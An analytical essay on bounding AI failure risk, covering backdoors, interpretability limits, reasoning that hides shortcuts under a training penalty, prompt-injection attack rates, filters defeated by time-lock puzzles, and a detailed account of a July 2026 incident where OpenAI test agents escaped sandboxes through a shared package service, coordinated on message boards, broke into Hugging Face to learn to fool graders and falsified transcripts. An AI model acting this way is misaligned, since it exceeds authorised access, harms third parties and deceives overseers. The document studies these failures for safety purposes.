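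*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples produces a model that follows the attacker's secret rule, then training is a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule, so the attacker could not plant a rule that was too hard for the defender to learn.

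Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit the theorem. When the secret was easy to learn, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and there are none for a failure that nobody has anticipated. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit a model's weights directly, or the case the Alignment Research Center fears, in which a capable model waits, without being trained to by an attacker, for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

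### Nanda's case for using interpretability as one layer

Without assuming malicious trainers, Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that people who want interpretability to guarantee safety hold tests of behaviour to a high standard but forget to apply it to interpretability. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and even the best tools for separating them make errors. More generally, he thinks it implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.

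He expects neither interpretability nor testing to become highly reliable against an AI much more intelligent than people if humans do the research. He is not very confident in this forecast, and he makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research.

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, because its mistakes may differ from those of other safeguards. How much it adds depends on how often it fails in the same cases as they do. Dung and Mai note that some interpretability techniques might fail if the important behaviour has no stable representation inside the model. Behavioural tests do not need such a representation, so in that respect they complement interpretability.

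By December 2025 his own team had acted on this view, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards methods it could check on practical tasks with current models. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, sums up his position by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Most of the replies to Nanda's post agree with him, and some go further. One commenter compares the field to neuroscience, where many people assume that easier access to neurons would solve the main problems. The commenter thinks interpretability researchers have that access and still face the same problems. Another argues that after finding a deceptive model, developers may still need to convince other people that it is deceptive or use it safely despite its deception, and that interpretability does not obviously help much with either.

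One commenter disagrees, and thinks developers need much less than a complete explanation. The commenter expects a fairly well-aligned model either to help make its successors better aligned or to hide its faults and pass them on, so interpretability would only have to show whether deception is low and falling or high and rising. That is a more realistic goal than listing every mechanism, but it requires a measure of deception that stays accurate from one model to the next, and double negatives could cause errors in the probes used in the sandbagging audit. Such a measure would also miss honest mistakes like the one with "temp" tables.

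### Written reasoning as a partial window

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it. Nanda ranks monitoring this reasoning above interpretability as a safeguard for the first very powerful systems. He accepts that the text can misrepresent what the model is doing, but expects that a model will need to write down its intermediate steps on the hardest tasks. A commenter replies that the systems most in need of monitoring may no longer reason in words.

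An accident at Google showed how a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect its behaviour. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without properly doing the task) had affected a model's written reasoning during one training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

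If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46.

Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it had improved a lot, when its behaviour had got worse. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop.

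This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But about one shortcut in nine was already missing from the reasoning when the run began, before the penalty could have had much effect.

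## Whether any bound survives a deliberate attacker

The failure rates discussed so far apply to some mix of ordinary use, but an attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure. Someone who wants the maintenance agent to destroy a database will look for a bug report that makes it do so, and then send that one. A system can therefore be extremely reliable in normal use and still be easy to attack, so security engineers ask whether it has any failure that somebody could find, whereas reliability engineers ask how often it fails in normal use.

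### How a few attackers change the failure rate

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, treat the users of a language model as a "fleet" that consists mostly of ordinary people and includes a small share of attackers. Let η be that share, p_a the chance that an attack succeeds, and p_o the chance that an ordinary use ends in failure. If everyone uses the system equally often, then

P(failure) = η · p_a + (1 − η) · p_o.

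Suppose 1 user in 10,000 attacks and succeeds 10% of the time, and everyone else meets a failure once in a billion uses. The two parts of the sum are

attackers: 0.0001 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000 uses,

everyone else: 0.9999 × 0.000000001 ≈ 1 in a billion uses.

Attackers cause about 10,000 times as many failures as ordinary users. At a million uses a day, attackers cause ten failures a day, while ordinary users encounter one roughly every three years. If the developer made ordinary use a thousand times safer, there would still be ten failures a day. Only 1 user in 100 million would have to be an attacker for the two groups to cause equal numbers of failures.

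Wang and colleagues estimate the total in stages, as Eshra and colleagues do. When at least 1 user in 1,000 was an attacker, their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. But the method requires η as an input, which someone else has to supply. They also calibrated the method on known attacks and had to recalibrate it for a second style of attack.

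Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, which is easy to misread. Let P̂ be the estimate and P the true probability, and assume that no stage overestimates its own part on average. Then a standard result called Ville's inequality gives

P(P̂ / P ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being less than 20 times the true rate. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 1 in 2 million. This protects a developer from false alarms but puts no upper limit on the risk, because the estimate could still be far too low.

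The success rate p_a isn't a constant either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an experiment on tricking an email assistant into sending a message its user had not authorised. Emails from a fixed set worked 0.67% of the time. An AI attacker that wrote its own emails and could revise them, with three series of up to 15 tries, succeeded in 96.7% of cases. At the original rate, 45 independent tries would have produced at least one success only about 26% of the time. The increase came from better emails, and mostly from the start, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

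Emails written to attack Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on other companies' models, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. A company that adds a second developer's model as a reviewer may therefore get less independence than it hoped. A developer who tests a system against a list of known attacks has measured p_a only for that list.

### What a filter cannot detect

Many developers put a filter in front of a model to reject harmful requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter of this kind can work.

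The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a long computation. In the best-known version, the puzzle's creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and picks a number r. The key to the message is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r again and again, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the squarings one after another. If t is a billion, that is a billion steps for the solver and a few thousand for the creator.

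Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for such a puzzle in every prompt, solves it and obeys the request inside. A much faster filter cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution the prompt looks just like an innocent one. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see the model's internals.
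- Innocent prompts vary a great deal, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The model is one that somebody built to solve the puzzles.

The last assumption limits the result most. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain, in which attackers exploited a flaw that people had considered theoretical. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, though one theft is little evidence of how often theoretical flaws become real ones.

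The result does not require the filter to be faster than the model if the model holds a secret key that helps the attacker. Such a model is more like one backdoored by a malicious developer, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan-approval example, than an honest developer's product.

A further theorem covers filters that check a model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues also construct the harm for this theorem. An answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution, and neither the model nor the filter can look up whether an answer is harmful. They acknowledge that filtering answers is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. A program that counts how many records a command would delete checks for harm of this easy kind, so the theorem does not undermine it. The theorem is more worrying for filters that check the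 maintenance agent's messages and code, where harm can be hard to see.

The company could also give the filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues, writing about the Scientist AI guardrail, object that somebody then has to align the filter, and that a trustworthy filter with the same abilities would make the untrusted model unnecessary. The objection is fair on cost, but a system that only predicts may be easier to trust than one that acts, and the company still needs something that acts.

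### Requests that an agent cannot tell apart

The usual defence against prompt injection is to train an agent to treat outside text as data and never as instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this is the wrong distinction, because a useful assistant has to act on some of the requests it reads. Whether it should act on a request depends on who is asking, on whose behalf and with what permission.

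Their proof concerns two situations that look identical to the agent. In one of them a request is legitimate. In the other an attacker has produced the same appearance without contradicting anything the agent can check. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, a, in both:

chance of obeying the attacker = a,

chance of refusing the legitimate request = 1 − a.

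An agent that refuses 95% of attacks that look the same as genuine requests will also refuse 95% of those requests. Großmann cites a similar result about advice: if an AI cannot tell harmless users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the harmless users helps the malicious ones too.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but it does not show that such a pair of situations always exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. They argue more broadly, but informally, that attackers can endlessly invent new contexts while each verification method covers only some of them. They expect the problem to grow as agents become more autonomous, but they do not conclude that defences are futile.

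Verification can distinguish a real request from a forged one. Suppose the maintenance agent gets a message, apparently from an engineer, asking it to restore somebody's access. If the company requires a digital signature on such requests, the agent can reject a forgery because it lacks the engineer's signature. The attacker then has to steal the engineer's key or fool the engineer, which is harder. But the company has to decide in advance which requests need a signature, and the engineers have to put up with the delay.

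Clear rules help as well. In another experiment without an attacker, a colleague's email contained one request that the agent had permission to carry out and one that it did not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user added that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. By the 3/n rule, observing no violations in 100 scenarios supports an upper limit of about 3% on the violation rate, but only for similar scenarios in which nobody is trying to cause a violation.

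The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* concludes from this admission that using agents for sensitive tasks such as banking is hard to justify. That seems too strong. Banks have never eliminated card fraud, but they tolerate it because they can cap the losses and reverse many of them. The conclusion is more convincing for confidential documents, because a leak can't be reversed.

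### The falling cost of search

A flaw is dangerous only if somebody finds it, and finding new ones used to take rare skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how quickly this is changing. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

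The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 rightly adds that the result does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record, so the model is clearly reliable under these conditions. The public version's safeguards would make an attacker's work harder, but they don't protect anyone from a comparable model without safeguards. Großmann cites research showing that people can fairly easily remove the safety training from models with downloadable parameters.

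The speed of the change matters as much as the result. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never got through Zero Energy. A company that had tested its own network against GPT-5.6 Sol might have stopped every attack and still learned almost nothing about how the network would hold up against the next model. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now says organisations must reassess their resilience.

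Researchers are also using AI to find flaws in software that people already rely on. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws got out early, and according to TechTarget the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation, so the defenders seem to have acted in time, though narrowly.

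### When an assumption beneath a proof fails

Most security proofs in cryptography are conditional. They show that anyone who could break a system could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, so that

P(break) ≤ P(someone solves the problem) + a tiny remainder.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. Like any clean test record, this evidence covers only the attackers who have tried so far.

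On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. They have not published their methods or named any algorithms.

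The chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 2 December the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several common encryption methods. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the agency did not say in its guidance that anyone has broken those methods, so the list cannot be used to identify the weak algorithms.

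A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the new standards use. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in some lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in its standards, but calls for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. The new standards therefore also rest on an unproved assumption, though a better one than that behind the standards they replace.

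In the union bound for proofs, the failure of an assumption like this belongs to P(W), the chance that the world model is wrong. It is an especially bad form of P(W), because every system that uses the algorithm becomes vulnerable at once. If someone found a way to forge the signatures that the maintenance agent checks, every company with the same scheme would lose that protection on the same day. (Nothing in the announcement says that signatures are affected.)

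Switching algorithms also cannot protect encrypted data that adversaries have already copied. Matishak and Martin quote the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting such data to decrypt later. A company whose encrypted backups were stolen last year can only hope that the contents will be out of date by the time they are decrypted.

The proofs about what filters cannot do share this dependence. Ball and colleagues note that a quantum computer would break the time-lock puzzle in their main construction, and that newer puzzles rely on a lattice-related problem. If somebody solved these problems, the proof that some models defeat every fast filter would also no longer hold, but that alone would not produce a working filter.

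### Proofs that cover every attacker in a class

Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, thinks attackers are the main reason to want proofs, because they look for the odd cases that tests miss. A proof can instead cover every action available to a stated class of attackers, A:

the system stays safe for every a in A.

Unlike any failure rate estimated by sampling, this claim includes no probability that an attacker could raise, and it holds however cleverly the attacker searches within A.

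Omohundro goes further and argues from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that any system that is actually safe must have a proof of safety. But the theorem covers only statements that hold in every structure satisfying the chosen axioms. A particular program can be safe even if the axioms don't settle whether it is, and a proof that does exist may be far too long to write down.

Deciding which attacks a proof must cover is hard. A proof about software may cover everything an attacker can type and still leave out attacks on the memory chip. One critic of Omohundro's view says that anyone could design a bridge that obeys all of today's engineering rules and still collapses, because those rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand. Omohundro agrees that current practice would not withstand a powerful adversary and therefore wants stricter rules. Engineers would still have to list what a determined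 saboteur could do.

An attacker also changes how much an error in the world model costs. With a 1% chance of a wrong model, and harm from only one wrong model in a thousand, model error added 1 in 100,000 to the risk. That discount assumed that people would come across the error by accident. If an attacker could find and exploit half of all such errors, the figure would be

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

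Even so, a proof narrows down where attackers and defenders need to look for flaws. The bugs that testers found in verified software were mostly where it connected to unverified components, and a company that knows this can put its monitors there.

### Taking access away

If the maintenance agent has no way to reach the backups, an attacker can't use a bug report to get it to delete them. This limit doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is or on what the agent believes.

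The company can sometimes shrink the attacker's options to a list short enough to check. Suppose one AI system reads bug reports but has no tools, and it can pass only two things to the agent that makes changes: one of 50 component names and a severity from 1 to 4. However inventive the report, the second agent can receive only

50 × 4 = 200 messages,

and the company can test every one of them thousands of times. The open-ended problem has become a finite one. The catch is that an agent can seldom repair a fault without reading the details, and once the details pass through, so can an attacker's text.

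"No way to reach" is also a claim about security. Zero Energy had strong controls meant to keep intruders out, but two models got in by routes that nobody had planted. A backup on a disconnected disk is safer than one behind a password on the same network, but it is slower to restore from, which matters when the site is down.

### Letting defenders search first

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The announcement supports her argument, because if two companies can separately find such weaknesses within a few months, a third probably can too.

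A small calculation shows how much an early search can achieve. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one. Without any defence, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If defenders first find and fix each flaw with 90% probability, it becomes

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^20 ≈ 18%.

That is a large improvement but still far from one in a million. The calculation treats the two searches as independent. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who go first will do better than 18%. Defenders will do worse if the attackers later get a stronger model, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors shows. Defenders also have to repeat the search with each new generation of models, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

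Fixing a weakness usually takes longer than finding it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to complete the move, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Until then, safety depends partly on keeping a secret, and the PHP case shows how quickly a secret can get out. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes readiness as the ability to switch algorithms quickly rather than faith in any single one. An organisation that can switch quickly needs less warning of a weakness.

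### A limit on the attacker's cost

Cryptographers seldom call an attack impossible. They estimate how much computing it would take, and are satisfied if the amount is impractically large. A company could try to make a similar claim about its agent, for example that nobody can steal the customer records for less than $1 million. If the records are worth $50,000 to a thief, that may be enough, and the company does not need to know how many thieves there are.

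If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, an attacker can expect to spend

c / q

before succeeding. At $168 per attempt and near-certain success, that is about $168. To raise it to $1 million at the same price per attempt, the company's defences would have to hold the success rate to about 1 in 6,000.

Evidence for such a limit is hard to get, because a successful attack shows only the most that the cheapest attack could cost. If an attack succeeds for $168, the cheapest attack costs no more than $168. The company needs to know that the cheapest attack costs at least $1 million, and testers who spend that much and fail have shown only that their own approach failed. Cryptography can establish minimum costs for whole classes of attack, but only if its assumptions hold.

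The limit also goes out of date. Suppose the cost of a given attack halves every six months. After five years, a $1 million attack would cost

$1,000,000 / 2^10 ≈ $977.

The halving time is invented, but any cost-based claim should include a figure like it, along with a date for checking it again. Attackers can also spread the cost across targets. An attacker who spends $1 million on a flaw in software that 10,000 companies use has paid $100 per company, so a limit that protects a single target may not protect a popular product.

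Cost deters only attackers who weigh it against what they could gain. A government that wants to shut down a power grid may not care about spending $1 million. When an AI agent attacks other systems without being told to, as agents did in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, it spends someone else's money.

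## What the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one told them to do this. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorisation.

### What happened

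The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the most its models could do, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Most of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly on one improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

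| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up the main message board |
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 | OpenAI, unaware of its own role, asks Hugging Face whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the test within six hours |
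| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face incident |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI learned of its part in the incident nine days after the intrusion began. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They had also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

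The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it, and OpenAI's version of the test did not include a check on how they got the answer. But in their written reasoning the agents assumed that a grader would check this, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that grader.

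### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI's precautions depended on four assumptions:

- The tasks had solutions.
- The agents could not communicate with one another.
- The agents would use a shared software service only to install software.
- If something went wrong, an alert would lead someone to stop the test.

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR reports that the benchmark's creators think 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the board. Per task, that makes an unsolved one

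(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer. The maintenance agent could end up in a similar position if its company gave it a bug that nobody can fix, a large budget and no acceptable way to give up.

The shared service let agents install software packages without internet access. OpenAI had not designed it as a barrier between agents, and METR notes that the service's makers do not seem to have either. Agents used it to leave messages and to reach the internet, so one component undermined their isolation from each other and from the internet, much as a shared cause can defeat several layers of safeguards at once.

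Alerts also failed to lead to a halt, starting two weeks before the intrusion, so it is hard to treat the whole incident as a surprise.

### Whether it was an unforeseen rare event

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But its own reports describe many of the same events happening earlier, on a smaller scale:

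- On 8 May, an agent in training had a task that required files it could not reach. It tried to get internet access and failed.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file.
- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the service. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
- On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service.
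- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service crash. Staff discovered the administrator-level intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again.

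According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash did not understand why the message board mattered. Some people at the company therefore knew about the hazard, but those deciding whether to restart the tests did not know enough about it to weigh the risk.

A separate precursor occurred outside OpenAI, on a German programming wiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits there in May and June, apparently to coordinate with one another. A timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) shows that a human moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. These agents were doing web research, so a message board can appear without a hacking test or a specially prepared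 sandbox.

The scale and coordination in July were new. Agents divided up the work, followed assignments from coordinators and ran experiments that risked their own tasks to help others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, even running for a very long time.

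A board of this kind can be likely even if very few agents would start one. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would do so, and that the test runs 20,000 agents. The chance that at least one of them starts a board is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Once one agent has started a board, the agents' behaviour is no longer independent, because the others only have to find it. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but METR found that two agents started boards about five hours apart, the second without knowing about the first. That would be unlikely if such behaviour were extremely rare.

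When OpenAI reviewed past training runs, it also found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data without permission as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded the probing. By the end of May, OpenAI knew that agents could communicate without authorisation, but not how likely this was. It had not foreseen how far the behaviour could go, but it had seen enough to justify investigating before running tens of thousands of agents.

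### Safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity. Its filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software around its coding product could cut a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during the test by more than 99%. A second AI model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

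This is plausible. METR did not assess the safeguards, which were outside its remit, but thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Still, OpenAI ran these experiments after the incident, on a failure it already understood, so they are better evidence about a repeat of this incident than about a failure nobody has described.

Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk. If it had applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and they might still have done harm, because single agents made several of the most important discoveries. But the harm might have fallen by much more than a hundredfold, since few other agents would have been left to build on those discoveries.

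The claim is about products, though, and developers will keep testing dangerous abilities with some safeguards off. In those tests, safety depends on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of written reasoning since July, and it also says the expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation. If the deployed system has the same improvements, detecting this incident is not a fair test of it.

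Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That change may matter as much as better detection, because a dangerous run should no longer continue while people are unsure about the alert.

### What the investigators could not establish

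METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover the earlier events in training, the quality of the safeguards or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the account says so.

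The data also had gaps. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, which it estimates contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week. Agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR says the agents were often unreliable. They missed data, reported differences that did not exist, and tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no deliberate lies but is not confident it would have caught them.

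The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the figures on why agents joined the attack. Researchers can check the counts against the stored messages, and METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts. METR's figures on the agents' reasons come from AI classifications that the team did not have time to check carefully.

OpenAI's report covers a longer period, but the company was investigating itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. METR provides some of the missing information, reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only one specified flaw.

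The wiki edits show how incomplete such records can be. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about the edits for weeks and confirmed them in September, after outside researchers had published their findings. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack and kept it out of METR's investigation. Part of the evidence is that the wiki received visits from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the edits stopped. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI had noticed the edits, but it does not show who knew or how much they understood.

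No rule clearly required faster disclosure. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and search the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). In this case, METR's team could not run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope.

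### METR's 44 incidents

AI agents had exceeded their instructions before the July attack. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR collected the cases for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

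METR did not choose the cases at random. It took 18 from its own evaluations, picking the most interesting after a quick review that found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Anthropic's share, nearly half the list, may reflect what the company publishes more than how its models behave.

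To turn the list into a rate, METR would need to know how many tasks agents had performed and what share of incidents came to light:

rate = listed incidents / (share that came to light × number of tasks).

If agents performed ten million tasks and one incident in ten became known, the incident rate would be about 1 in 23,000 tasks. If they performed a billion tasks and every incident became known, it would be about 1 in 23 million. The list is compatible with either rate, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

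The Hugging Face incident doesn't give a rate either. OpenAI said only that it had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers could have been 3.5% of 20,000 or less than 1% of 80,000. Neither percentage would apply to ordinary use, because the safeguards were off and many tasks were impossible. The 700 agents also influenced one another, so they were not independent trials, and for some purposes they should be counted as one attack in one evaluation.

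METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives a qualitative limit on "rogue deployments", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

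The July events are consistent with that limit, since OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day of the decisive alert, though it did not find and shut down one last version of the research model until 29 July. But the limit applies only once somebody is actively investigating, and by then the agents had been on the internet for 11 days. The limit also described the agents of early 2026. No agent in the 44 cases effectively erased or disabled the evidence against it, but by July some agents could falsify parts of their own transcripts.

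### What each of the four views can claim

The incident is better evidence that a model can recognise a limit and ignore it than that nobody could have written the limit down. The agents' instructions limited them to one method, and one agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. People who argue that complete coverage is impossible can still point out that nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned for hundreds of agents organising themselves through a software service, although a gap in the rules did not cause the attack. The incident also fits Marklund and colleagues' concern about capable agents pursuing a fixed objective, although here the agents were partly wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

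Supporters of proofs can argue that isolation is a good property to try to prove. "No data passes from this sandbox to the internet" is a short specification, and engineers designed most of the machinery it describes. But the proof would have had to cover the shared service, which had flaws that nobody had yet found. If the engineers had assumed that the service only delivered packages, the proof could have been valid and the agents would still have got out. No one had attempted such a proof, so the incident doesn't show whether it was feasible.

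For the safety engineers, the case supports independent barriers, prompt reporting of near misses and a clear rule about when to stop. OpenAI made repairs after the small failures of May and June, but resumed the tests without a full investigation.

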